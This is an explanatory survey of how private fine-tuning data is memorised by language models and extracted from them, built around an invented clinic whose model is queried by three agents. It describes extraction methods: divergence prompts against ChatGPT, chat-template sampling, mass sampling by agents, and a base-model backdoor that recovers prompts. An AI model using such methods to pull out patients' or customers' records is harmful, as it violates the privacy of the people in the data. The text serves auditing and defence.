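# Recovering a fine-tuned language model's training data through other models and agents

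## What fine-tuning is and how its data can reach another agent

Training data extraction is the recovery of training records from a finished machine-learning model. Large language models, which are trained on a very large body of writing to produce text, sometimes reproduce these records word for word.

Many organisations fine-tune an existing language model, called the base model, by training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. A hospital might use its clinical reports, and a bank might use its letters to customers. Such records tend to be more private than the web pages used to train the base model, and outsiders can often query the fine-tuned model, copy it or train it further for their own purposes. Some of these queries come from agents, which are language models that act over several steps, using tools or exchanging messages with other agents. An agent can send a model thousands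 of queries overnight without anyone reading them.

In this field, memorisation means that a model gives a training record more probability than general patterns in the data would explain. Extraction means getting the model to output such a record. A model can memorise a record that no known prompt makes it output, so a failed extraction is poor evidence that the record was not memorised. Membership inference means judging whether a given record was in the training data, without necessarily recovering it.

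### From next-token prediction to a fine-tuned model

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to give a higher probability to the actual next token in the training text. The penalty for each token, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is about 4.6 if the model gave the right token a 1% chance, 0.7 at 50%, and close to zero if the model was nearly certain. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the ideal solution to this task is to memorise what follows every sequence of tokens in the training set. Very large training sets keep models well short of that,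 and most of what they learn is general.

A base model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that responds to a question about the capital of France with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning changes this behaviour. The developer collects prompts paired with the answers the model should give, and continues the same next-token training on them.

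Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The score may come from a second model that has learned people's preferences, or from a simple check, such as whether a sum is right. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, got a model trained this way to output some of its training questions verbatim, even though the training doesn't require the model to copy text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, count both kinds of training as fine-tuning. This definition is sensible for an auditor because any update to the weights can carry data into them.

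LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, makes such updates by training far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning does. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA of rank 8 trains two matrices with 65,536 numbers in total. The product of these two matrices has the same shape as the original matrix, and the software adds it to the original. The small matrices can be saved in their own file, called an adapter, and shared separately from the base model. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (Wang and Li, 2025) found that LoRA memorised significantly less than full fine-tuning, but this does not rule out some memorisation.

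The chat template is the set of special tokens that mark which parts of a conversation are the operator's standing instructions, the user's messages and the assistant's replies. Developers usually introduce these tokens after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Barbero and colleagues suspect that a model therefore associates them with data from the later stages. Someone who controls the template can start an empty user turn and let the model fill it in, and the result often resembles the model's fine-tuning prompts. Closed services apply the template themselves, so their ordinary clients can't do this.

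### Which tokens the training loss covers

Each fine-tuning example has a prompt and an answer, and the developer decides which of the two the loss covers. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, use the common version, which amounts to

$$\text{loss} = -\big[\log P(a_1 \mid q) + \log P(a_2 \mid q, a_1) + \dots + \log P(a_n \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})\big]$$

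where *q* is the prompt, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the tokens of the answer, and *P* is the probability that the model gives a token after everything to the right of the bar. The sum runs over answer tokens only. Lambert gives the reason: the model should learn to respond, and it has no need to predict what users will ask.

In practice, developers do not all compute the loss on the same parts of a conversation. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) compared different loss weightings on five language models and got the best results with a low to moderate weight on the prompt. Some developers train on the prompts without having chosen to, because their training framework does so by default. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, report this default in several open frameworks, including version 0.15.1 of Hugging Face's popular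 TRL library. In long conversations, developers also choose whether to train on every assistant turn or only the last.

The exclusion also depends on markup that the software can find. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes new special tokens placed around tool output so that training can skip it. Ordinary brackets had marked tool output before, but they merge with neighbouring characters into hundreds of different tokens, so the software could not mask them reliably. An auditor should ask to see which tokens are masked in a few real examples, rather than rely on the name of the setting.

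A prompt left out of the loss still influences every update to the weights, because the formula conditions each answer token on *q*. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, using personal names that appeared in the inputs but never in the answers. They found that fine-tuning could still make models more likely to produce those names.

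### A clinic and three agents

In an invented example, a clinic fine-tunes an open model on 5,000 case notes. Each prompt is a note, and each answer is a doctor's short summary of it, including a diagnosis. The clinic then lets three outside agents query the model: one that books appointments, an insurer's agent that checks claims, and a research agent that looks for patterns across patients. One of the notes is about Ines Varga, aged 61, who has type 2 diabetes. The model later sends the insurer's agent a sentence that names her and her diagnosis. That sentence could have come from four places.

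**The weights.** The patient's note was in the fine-tuning data. Training raised the probability of her diagnosis after her name, and the model produced it even though nothing in its context mentioned her illness. This is the only case in which the model's output revealed fine-tuning data.

**The context** is the text available to a model when it answers, including instructions, messages and retrieved documents. Perhaps the insurer's agent had pasted a referral letter into its question, and the model repeated a line of it. A model never trained on the clinic's notes would have done the same. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) show this with a deliberately silly test. They asked a capable open model to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 others, and it repeated both equally well. Schwarzschild and colleagues found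 that models that could reproduce a secret code from the prompt failed to recall it once it was removed, even after extensive repetition in training.

**Agent memory or a retrieved document.** Agent memory is a store outside the weights where an agent keeps records of past interactions. Suppose the booking agent discussed Varga's diabetes check-up on Tuesday, and the clinic's software saved a summary. On Thursday the software retrieved that summary and added it to the context alongside the insurer's question. A search over the clinic's files could also have added such text. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents, lists memory as one of six such places, along with databases, files, document indexes, tools and the messages between agents. It warns that text written to memory in one session can appear in another, before a different user. The text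 passes through the context before it is disclosed, but the insurer's agent never sent it, and a transcript of the visible conversation would not contain it.

The insurer's question mentioned that Varga is 61 and takes metformin, the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes. Almost any language model would correctly guess the disease from general knowledge. Carlini and colleagues describe a milder case, in which GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, completed a San Francisco street address with a correct postcode for the city.

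A model can often guess details from text it never trained on. Szep and colleagues worked with private German discharge reports from a Munich hospital, and gave models the 50 tokens before a patient's or doctor's name together with the name's first letter. Llama 3.1 8B produced the right name 83 times before it was fine-tuned on the reports and 48 times afterward. For the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning raised the count from 25 to 91, although the number of distinct names stayed at 15. The fine-tuned models' counts would therefore be misleading without the base models' counts for comparison.

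The right repair depends on which of the four sources the diagnosis came from. If it came from the weights, the clinic has to change the model or restrict its outputs. If it leaked from memory, the clinic has to delete the entry or improve the access rules, and retraining would not help. The first checks are easy. The clinic can ask again in a fresh session with the letter removed and the memory store switched off, then put the same question to the base model. Proving the source takes more evidence, in particular a matched control, which is a record that the model never trained on but that resembles the training records in every relevant respect.

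Most studies of leakage in agent teams plant their secret in a prompt or a memory store, so their results provide little evidence about leakage from the weights. Lahjouji and Colaco also leave memorised training data out of their survey, except where it touches an agent's other stores.

### Who might extract the data, and with what access

Outsiders mostly have black-box access, which lets them send inputs and read outputs but not see the weights. Some services also return token probabilities. Other parties have more access to the model.

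| Who | Access | In the clinic example | What they could want |
|---|---|---|---|
| A peer agent that reads text | Sends messages and reads replies | The insurer's agent | One personal detail, such as a named patient's diagnosis |
| A client that sees token probabilities | As above, plus the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens | The research agent, on a richer interface | An exact record, or confirmation that a record was in the data |
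| A holder of the weights | Every probability, any chat template, no limit on queries | A partner hospital that runs its own copy | Exact records in bulk |
| The trainer of a student model | A large collection of the model's outputs, sometimes with probabilities | A firm that builds a cheaper model from the clinic model's answers | A dataset useful enough to train a rival |
| The supplier of the base model | Control of the weights before fine-tuning, black-box access afterwards | The company that published the open model | The prompts, which here are the case notes |
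| A party that trains the model further | The weights, or a service that fine-tunes on uploaded data | A contractor who adapts the model for another clinic | Exact records from the earlier training |

Commercial services differ in how many token probabilities they return. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude as returning none, Microsoft's Azure service as returning those of the top five tokens, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini as returning those of the top twenty. With probabilities, a client can see that a diagnosis was a close second choice even if it never appeared in the text. Without them, the client has to sample the model repeatedly. If the model gives a particular sentence a probability of one in a thousand, a thousand independent attempts have about a 63% chance of producing it at least once. An agent can make that many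 attempts unnoticed unless the clinic counts queries.

Extracting an exact record means reproducing a long run of tokens without error. A single personal detail, such as a diagnosis, may take three or four tokens, which makes it easier to extract and much easier to guess.

Prompts are also valuable because they are harder to replace than answers. Zhang and colleagues, who studied a dishonest supplier of base models, observe that anyone who has a good prompt can get it answered elsewhere but can't recover the prompt from the answer alone. The risk to the clinic is more direct and more serious, because its prompts are the patients' notes.

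A rival doesn't need a verbatim copy of the training data. Barbero and colleagues used the chat template to sample about 930,000 training examples from OLMo 2, an open model, and fine-tuned a base model on them. The resulting model scored 60.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 61.2% for a model trained on the original data. It did much worse on a test of following instructions, scoring 50% compared with 66%. For most commercial purposes, that is probably close enough to worry the owner of the data.

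The last three rows of the table involve training. A student model is trained on the outputs of another model, its teacher, and can inherit some of what the teacher memorised. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students could reproduce a non-trivial share of the private text that their teachers had memorised. A record need not even appear in the student's own training data. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) found that students picked up memorised items from the teacher's output probabilities on other items. The inheritance is partial, though. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained directly on the data memorised many examples that the student did not.

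Fine-tuning can also make it easier to extract data from a model's earlier training. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public interface and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles that came from its earlier training, not from the new dataset. This requires only an account with a service that offers fine-tuning, not a copy of the weights.

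Training data can also leak without an attacker. Carlini and colleagues found a memorised training example among 1,000 samples that OpenAI had published to demonstrate GPT-3. Similarly, the clinic's booking agent could receive a patient's history in reply to an honest question about Thursday's appointments.

### History, 2019 to 2023

The systems described here are out of date, but the methods are still in use. The first method is the canary, an invented record that a tester places in training data to measure its later appearance. In *The Secret Sharer* (2018, presented at a conference in 2019), Carlini, Liu and colleagues added one sentence containing a social security number to a small collection of financial news and trained a modest network on it. Given the opening words and the first few digits, the network supplied the rest. In a second experiment, the canary was a random nine-digit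 number. The trained network rated it about 15 times more probable than the next most likely number, which differed from it in one digit. The team used such rankings to build a measure called exposure, and they describe applying it to Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in email.

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues attacked GPT-2 to extract real secrets rather than planted ones. They had the model generate a large amount of text, then picked out passages to which it assigned a much higher probability than a second model did. Of 1,800 candidates, more than 600 were verbatim training text, which OpenAI helped to confirm. One contained a person's name, address, and phone and fax numbers. GPT-2 leaked this text even though its training loss was only about 10% below its loss on new text. Many researchers had assumed that a model leaks only if it overfits, meaning that it does much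 better on its training data than on new text.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, extracted training data from ChatGPT. It at first seemed about 50 times more private than any earlier model, but they then found a kind of prompt that made it abandon its chat style and emit training data at 150 times its normal rate. With about $200 of queries, they recovered over ten thousand examples, which they verified against nine terabytes of public web text. Training ChatGPT to behave as a polite assistant had hidden the memorised text without removing it. The prompts worked only on that model, and the team gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing.

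Researchers have extracted pretraining data from both GPT-2 and ChatGPT, most of it already public. Research has since turned to the private datasets used to fine-tune models. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) studies extraction from assistants that carry out structured tasks, similar to the clinic's booking agent. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that extraction rose sharply once a sensitive record appeared often enough in the fine-tuning data. This threshold varied substantially between models, and even between training runs.

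## What a model memorises during fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model can memorise a training record word for word, its approximate content, or only a link between two facts in it. A test for one of these can miss the others, so an auditor needs to know which one a study measured.

### Forms of memorisation

Verbatim memorisation means that the model can reproduce training text exactly. The usual test supplies the start of a record and checks the continuation. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith, 2026) supplies 50 tokens and requires the next 50 to match, with the model choosing its most probable token every time. The clinic's model would count as having memorised the doctor's summary of Ines Varga's case if it received the first half and finished it word for word. A peer agent that only reads text can run this test if it already has the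 opening.

In near-verbatim memorisation, the output differs from the record by a short word or a change of tense, such as "presented with thirst" for "presents with thirst". An exact-match test would count this as a failure, although Varga would hardly care. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) measure similarity by the number of single-character edits that separate two texts, and count a pair as a match above 0.75 or 0.80, depending on the dataset. Text-only access is enough here too, and the attacker need not know how any record begins. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics questions, then asked it for questions topic by topic, averaging 100 requests per topic. This recovered 2.38% of the training questions nearly word for word after ordinary fine-tuning, before they tried to increase the rate by planting records in the training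 data.

In semantic memorisation, the model reproduces the content of its training text but changes the wording or the numbers. The clinic's model might describe "a woman in her early sixties with adult-onset diabetes, started on metformin". Furukawa and Oprea convert both texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and count a cosine similarity of 0.85 or more as a match. Text-only access is enough for this test, but a match is weak evidence about any one person, because many of the clinic's patients are women in their sixties who take metformin.

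An association is a link between two items, such as a name and a diagnosis. The model may answer "type 2 diabetes" when asked about Varga by name, even if it can't reproduce a single sentence of her summary. The clinic worries most about this form of memorisation because an insurer's agent already has the name. A client that can see token probabilities can also detect an association too weak to determine the model's answer.

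Counterfactual memorisation is the difference that one record makes to the model. To measure it, a researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data, then compares the record's average log-probability under the models trained on it with its average under the others. If Varga's diagnosis is equally probable in both groups, the model can predict it without having seen Varga's record. This measurement requires the training data and the means to train more models, not just queries to a finished one, so in practice only the clinic and its auditor can do it.

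### Target reference advantage

Training many models is expensive, and Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, get by with two. They split the dataset at random into halves and train one model on each half with the same settings. For a record in the first half, the model trained on that half is the target and the other is the reference. The target reference advantage (TRA) of a token is

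$$\text{TRA}_t = \log P_{\text{target}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log P_{\text{reference}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t* and *x*₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it. For a detail that spans several tokens, they take the average.

Suppose the clinic puts 2,500 notes in each half and Varga's note falls in the target's half. The auditor gives both models her name and asks for the diagnosis. The target gives the word "diabetes" a probability of 0.60, and the reference gives it 0.03. Treating the word as one token, and using natural logarithms,

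$$\text{TRA} = \log 0.60 - \log 0.03 = -0.51 + 3.51 = 3.00$$

which means that the target finds the word 20 times as probable as the reference does.

The next word in the clinic's usual phrasing is "mellitus". Both halves contain hundreds of diabetic patients, so both models have learned that "mellitus" tends to follow "diabetes". The target gives it a probability of 0.97 and the reference 0.96, so the TRA is 0.01. Patterns common to both halves raise both probabilities by about the same amount, and the subtraction removes their effect. The base model would be a poorer reference. Because it wasn't trained on the clinic's phrasing, it might give "mellitus" only 0.40. The TRA would then be 0.89, and the auditor would mistake the clinic's usual phrasing for a leak.

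If the auditor repeated the random split many times, the average TRA would equal the record's counterfactual memorisation at half the full dataset size. A single pair of models gives a noisy estimate. For example, if another split had led the reference model to assign "diabetes" a probability of 0.06 instead of 0.03, the TRA would be 2.30. The method also requires each person's details to lie in only one half, so the clinic should split the data by patient. If Varga had two notes, one in each half, both models would learn her diagnosis and the TRA would fall towards zero.

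The expected TRA, averaged over every token that the loss covers, equals the gap between the loss on new records and the loss on training records, which most developers already monitor. That average can be small even when a few tokens, such as those in a phone number, have a very large TRA.

### What makes memorisation grow

Earlier studies mostly compared the risks of different training methods and tasks. Borkar and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Mireshghallah and others on how susceptibility to memorisation differs between fine-tuning methods. *PrivAuditor*, a 2024 benchmark by Zhu, Chen and colleagues, runs membership inference against seven ways of adapting a model, from full fine-tuning to LoRA and trainable prompts. According to Szep and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues found in 2024 that fully fine-tuned models memorised more when they learned to summarise or converse than when they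 learned to classify text or answer questions.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues changed one factor at a time on three datasets. The first contains student essays with annotated names, email addresses and phone numbers, which the curators had replaced with realistic substitutes. The second contains invented job applications, each with a few hundred words of messy paperwork, from which the model must extract the applicant's email, phone number and address. The third contains real clinical case reports, each with an invented patient identifier, and the model must name the patient's diagnosis. The loss covers every token of the essays in the first dataset, but only the answers in the other two.

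The team tested the model's recall of the applicant and patient records "closed book". The training text included the dossier or case report, but the test prompt gave only the applicant's name and application number, or the patient identifier. A correct answer was therefore either memorised or a lucky guess, and comparison with held-out records shows how often guessing succeeds. The essays had no separate questions, so the team made sure that the sensitive detail did not appear earlier in the text shown to the model.

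Training time had a large effect on memorisation. Developers usually set some records aside, measure the loss on them after each pass through the training data, and keep the version of the model with the lowest loss, called the validation minimum. Memorisation kept rising until about ten times as many passes, then levelled off. Across 35 configurations of the applicant data, the average secret was 2.6 times as probable for training applicants as for unseen ones at the validation minimum, and 112 times as probable after longer training. Some of the overtrained models were too poor to deploy. One essay model's loss on new text, for example, rose from 3.5 to 11.1. Real products should therefore be compared with the results at the validation minimum.

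Smaller datasets led to more memorisation per record. After a fixed, long training run, the same probability ratio fell from about 5,500 with 20 applicants to 2.7 with 2,198. On most of the data, small datasets did not need more passes to reach the minimum validation loss, so the likelier explanation is that each record gets a larger share of the updates and there is less shared structure to learn.

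Higher learning rates, meaning larger changes to the weights at each step, also increased memorisation in 14 of 15 series of runs. This held even between models with the same training loss, so it wasn't just because the higher-rate runs had trained further. On the clinical cases, a score based only on the model's own probabilities rose from about 0.3 to 0.8, where 0 is chance and 1 separates training records from new ones perfectly. TRA hardly changed, because its reference model also trains at the higher rate and the general gain in confidence cancels out. An outsider has no reference model, so they can use only the first score. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they can't explain why a lower learning rate reduces memorisation.

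Model size had no consistent effect on memorisation at the lowest validation loss. On the essays, the largest model memorised most when every size used the same learning rate, but least when it used a lower rate. With only 20 clinical cases, larger models memorised more. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, far smaller than the models an organisation would now choose. The directions of the effects are more likely to carry over to larger models than their magnitudes.

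### Why a model stores what it can't work out

A variant of the applicant data shows which details end up in the weights. In this variant, the answer was a portal number that a script computed from six facts in the dossier, using a rule the text never stated. The five rules ranged from a small lookup table to a weighted sum of all six facts that wraps around at 10,000. The dossiers were the same under every rule.

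The models learned the easiest rule well enough to apply it to applicants they had never seen, and under that rule they had memorised almost none of the portal numbers when validation loss was lowest. They never learned the other four rules, and they memorised more portal numbers under each of them. After further training under one hard rule, the 160-million and 1-billion-parameter models could reproduce 15 to 20% of the training applicants' portal numbers from the name and application number alone, while the reference models reproduced none.

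The training loss explains this. At each token, training raises the model's score for the correct answer by an amount proportional to 1 − *P*, where *P* is the probability the model already gives it. Once a model has learned the rule, it may give the right digit a probability of 0.99, so 1 − *P* is only 0.01 and the update stores almost nothing about this particular applicant. A model that can't learn the rule gives the right digit a probability of about 0.1, so 1 − *P* is 0.9 on every pass. The applicant's identity is the only thing in the prompt that reliably predicts the number, so these larger updates teach the model to associate the number with the name.

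Likewise, in the clinic example, a capable model can infer Varga's diabetes from the blood sugar readings in her note, so it has little need to store the diagnosis separately. If the summaries also end with an insurance number that appears nowhere in the notes, the model can only memorise it. Whether a detail can be inferred depends on the model as well as the data, since a weaker model might fail to infer the diagnosis and have to memorise that too.

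Rare, unpredictable details inside otherwise easy data are especially exposed. In one experiment, 1% of 2,000 examples asked for the applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that was not in the dossier. When the team trained on those 20 examples alone, validation loss reached its minimum after one pass, because there was nothing general to learn. When the 20 were mixed with the easy examples, training continued for about ten passes, because the easy majority kept improving the validation loss. The secret numbers' probability relative to the reference was 66 times higher after training on the mixture than after training on the 20 alone for a 70-million-parameter model, and 15 times higher for a 160-million-parameter one. Results varied so much between training runs that only the order of magnitude is meaningful. The essays are similar, because the prose determines when training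 stops and the phone numbers don't affect it.

This effect has a limit. When a few clinical cases were placed among job applications, the small models memorised the cases strongly, but models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters did not show the same jump in memorisation. The larger models learned the majority task within one or two passes, so training stopped early. For a clinic with a handful of unusual patients, the number of passes is therefore a better guide to memorisation than the shape of the validation curve.

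### Secrets in the prompt and secrets in the answer

Schwarzschild and colleagues at OpenAI tested derivability with canaries. They computed the loss only on the answers, and each canary's answer contained a secret code. The prompt either showed the code plainly, showed it encoded, or had it blacked out. At test time they hid the code in every case and measured exposure, which depends on how the true code ranks among the alternatives. With 10,000 possible codes, exposure is 13.29 if the true code ranks first and 1 if it ranks in the middle.

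In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, fine-tuned to sort bank customers' questions, blacked-out codes reached the maximum median exposure by 16 appearances in the training data. Codes that were visible in the prompt were still below 1.2 after 64 appearances. The contrast was even greater in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads screenshots, where blacked-out codes reached the maximum after 4 appearances and visible ones were still at 1.39 after 128.

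The loss covered the code in all of these runs, so the choice of loss tokens can't explain the difference. A model that sees the code in its prompt can lower its loss by copying. Given a different code at test time, the bank model copied it every time and the screenshot model copied it 91% of the time. Encoded codes fell in between. Reversing the code in blocks of eight characters and shifting each character by four places gave a median exposure of 8.76 after four appearances, although the prompt still contained enough to work out the answer.

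Data cleaning that removes a detail from the prompt alone may therefore be worse than leaving the detail in both the prompt and the response. Suppose the clinic removes patients' names from the notes but forgets to remove them from the summaries. The model can no longer copy the names from the notes, so it has to memorise them to produce the summaries correctly.

In the applicant data, too, the email, phone number and address were visible in the prompt and repeated in the answer, yet the small Pythia models memorised them once training continued past the lowest validation loss. These models may copy less reliably. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that a model that has not learned to copy might memorise even visible secrets, but they did not test this.

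Exposure also depends on when a code appears during training. With a constant learning rate, codes that appeared eight times in the bank model's training had a median exposure of 3.68 if all eight appearances fell in the first fifth of the run and 13.29 if they fell in the last fifth. With a learning rate that declines over the run, as is common, the early codes had the higher median, at 8.76 compared with 1.32 for the late ones. In the screenshot model, adding other canaries that appeared more often raised the median exposure of codes that appeared once from 4.11 to 6.99. The number of copies of a record is therefore a poor guide to its risk unless the rest of the training schedule is also known.

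### Can a model leak text that the loss skips?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model can't memorise fine-tuning prompts that are left out of the loss, and that extracting them is therefore infeasible. Their attack recovers prompts through a backdoor hidden in the base model. In an experiment on an instruction dataset called Dolly, the attack stopped working when they left the prompts out of the loss.

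The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that this attack fails on this dataset. The clinical cases in the TRAP study contradict the general claim about memorisation. The patient identifiers were in the prompt, outside the loss, but the loss on the diagnosis was enough for the models to learn which identifier went with which diagnosis. Someone who knows an identifier can recover the diagnosis, although getting the model to list the identifiers would be harder.

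Furukawa and Oprea also repeated their experiment with the loss computed only on answers. The model leaked fewer near-verbatim questions, but planted training records still increased the leakage. Barbero and colleagues recovered questions used in reinforcement learning, which also suggests that a model can memorise questions it isn't trained to produce. The OpenAI canaries don't test this, because every code was in an answer the model was trained to produce.

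Szep and colleagues come closest to a direct test, since the names they looked for appeared only in the inputs. Their evidence against the claim is limited because they do not state outright whether the loss skipped the input tokens, and they trained with TRL, which in at least one version includes prompts by default. The effect was also unstable. The rise from 25 to 91 correct names in the smallest Llama model came from one training run, and four more runs with different random seeds gave between 29 and 36.

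The clinic should leave prompts out of the loss, because this probably protects most of their wording. It does not protect anything the answers repeat, and the model can still learn to link a name in the prompt to a fact in the answer, so the clinic still has to test the finished model.

Szep and colleagues also found that a name's frequency in the hospital letters explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in the letterheads were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the team raised the learning rate about tenfold. They suspect that a name's usefulness to the task affects memorisation more than repetition does, which fits the idea that the loss on the answer determines what gets stored.

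Fine-tuning reduced some kinds of leakage. In the hospital letters, the base model completed 775 postcodes correctly and the fine-tuned model completed 30. Szep and colleagues attribute the drop to fine-tuning replacing the base model's general guesses with a narrower clinical style. Increasing the LoRA rank from 8 to 64 left the total number of extracted names at 40 but raised the number of different names from 17 to 23, so the total alone may not show how many people are affected.

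Their results did not follow the 2024 ranking of tasks. The most names came from a dataset of synthetic financial documents that the model had learned to classify, and fewer came from the hospital letters, where it had learned to write follow-up plans. But most of the apparent leakage of financial names was there before fine-tuning, since the base model already produced 3,402 of them and the fine-tuned model produced 3,601.

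### Predicting memorisation before training

Borkar and colleagues ask whether an organisation can find the risky records before it trains. They compute a few numbers for each record, using only the base model. One is how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. Others measure how improbable the text is under the base model and how evenly that improbability is spread over the tokens. For the last group, they take a single training step on the record, measure how much its loss falls, and then discard the step.

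A classifier learns from examples to turn these numbers into a risk score, so someone must fine-tune a model once and record which texts it reproduces verbatim. The team fine-tuned for one pass on a million 128-token sequences from each of six sources, and removed the sequences that the base model could already complete. For Pythia-1.4B, the classifier ranks a random memorised sequence above a random unmemorised one at least 90% of the time on every source. A classifier trained on one source, model family and size also worked on others, so a clinic might not have to run the first fine-tuning itself.

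How useful the ranking is in practice depends on the kind of text. On general web pages, the 1% of sequences ranked riskiest contained 95% of those that Pythia-1.4B later memorised. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the top 1% contained only 7%. About 4% of WildChat sequences were memorised, compared with 0.015% for web pages, and they were harder to tell apart from ordinary text. An organisation that fine-tunes on customer conversations would have to inspect about a fifth of them to find roughly half of those memorised. Even on web pages, where the ranking works best, more than nine in ten of the highest-ranked sequences are false alarms. That may be tolerable, because removing the highest-ranked sequences substantially reduced memorisation with almost no loss in the model's usefulness.

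Borkar and colleagues also found that memorisation increased with model size, in proportion to the parameter count raised to a power between 0.39 and 0.83, so a model ten times as large would memorise between 2.5 and 6.8 times as many sequences. In the TRAP study, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that size had no consistent effect, but they measured something different. They scored short secrets at the point where validation loss was lowest, while Borkar and colleagues counted verbatim continuations after a single pass.

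The same difference limits how useful the classifier is for personal details. A sequence counts as memorised only if the model gets 50 tokens in a row correct, and text that the base model already predicts well starts closer to that threshold. Sequences whose loss starts high and falls slowly were the hardest to predict. An insurance number in a routine summary is only a few tokens long, so it could be strongly memorised even if the whole passage never matches. A clinic that uses such a ranking should apply it to long passages and search for identifiers separately.

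## Deciding what counts as extraction and measuring it

Correct outputs alone don't prove memorisation, because a model may have predicted a record or copied it from its prompt. Cooper and colleagues criticise two opposite mistakes in recent research. Some studies count matches of a few tokens as extraction, although a good model could guess many of them. Others treat all extraction as unreliable evidence of memorisation, because models can sometimes complete text they never trained on.

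Cooper and colleagues argue that a claim of memorisation always needs a comparison showing that the model gives a training record a higher probability than it gives to similar records outside the training data. They illustrate this with an earlier method, which searches for a prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. On Llama 2 13B, the method counted as memorised both a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training had ended. The method's result is therefore not evidence that the model memorised Gretzky's line, although it may well have done so.

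### A test with matched controls

The auditor chooses matched controls from the same source as the training records, in the same format and at the same length, and scores both groups with the same prompts and settings. The score is usually the probability that the model gives to the rest of a record after seeing its opening. Cooper and colleagues turn the scores into a conformal p-value,

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high as the record}}{N + 1}$$

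where *N* is the number of controls.

Suppose the clinic's auditor wants to know whether the model memorised the summary of Ines Varga's note. The auditor invents 999 notes with summaries in the clinic's style, keeps them out of training, and scores all 1,000 summaries. Four of the invented summaries score at least as high as Varga's, so *p* = (1 + 4) / 1,000 = 0.005. If the model had not been trained on her note, her score would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, and would reach the top five once in 200 times. If the auditor decided beforehand to accept a 1% risk of a false alarm, they can report that the model memorised the summary.

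With 99 controls, *p* can never fall below 0.01, so an auditor who wants a stricter limit needs more controls. Each record tested also has its own risk of a false alarm, so if the auditor tests all 5,000 notes at the 1% level, about 50 would pass by chance even if the model had memorised nothing.

The result depends on how closely the controls match the note being tested, and invented notes are a risky choice for testing a real one. If another language model wrote them, they may be more predictable than doctors' prose, and their high scores would hide real memorisation. Invented notes may also contain odd combinations of drugs and illnesses, in which case their low scores would make ordinary notes look memorised. Real notes that the clinic held back at random before training make better controls. Invented notes do work very well for testing a canary. The auditor writes 1,000 notes, picks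 one at random to train on, and holds back the other 999, so the canary differs from its controls only by chance.

If a record fails the test, that is no evidence that it is safe, and the same is true of a failed extraction. A different prompt might reveal the record, or the controls may be so predictable that hardly any record could beat them. The test limits false alarms but not the number of memorised records it misses.

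### Results on Wikipedia and on books

Cooper and colleagues applied the comparison to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from entries dated between January 2021 and the training cutoff in December 2023, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. The model saw 50 tokens of each passage and always chose its most probable next token. It completed the next 10 tokens correctly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the controls, which is the false-positive rate. About a quarter of the apparent extraction can therefore be explained without memorisation. When the model had to complete 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The second figure came from a single control, which turned out to overlap with the training data.

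Longer completions gave lower raw rates but stronger evidence of memorisation. A 10-token completion needed a probability of 0.95 to stand out from the controls, while a 50-token one needed only about 0.000009. With false positives held to about 0.1%, the memorisation rate after subtracting the controls' rate was 2.64% for 50-token completions and 1.06% for 10-token ones.

Length matters mainly because it makes a string harder to guess. The clinic's most sensitive details are only a few tokens long, but short details can also be hard to guess. A model would almost never produce a random nine-digit insurance number correctly by chance for a patient it had not trained on. "Type 2 diabetes" is about as short but far easier to guess.

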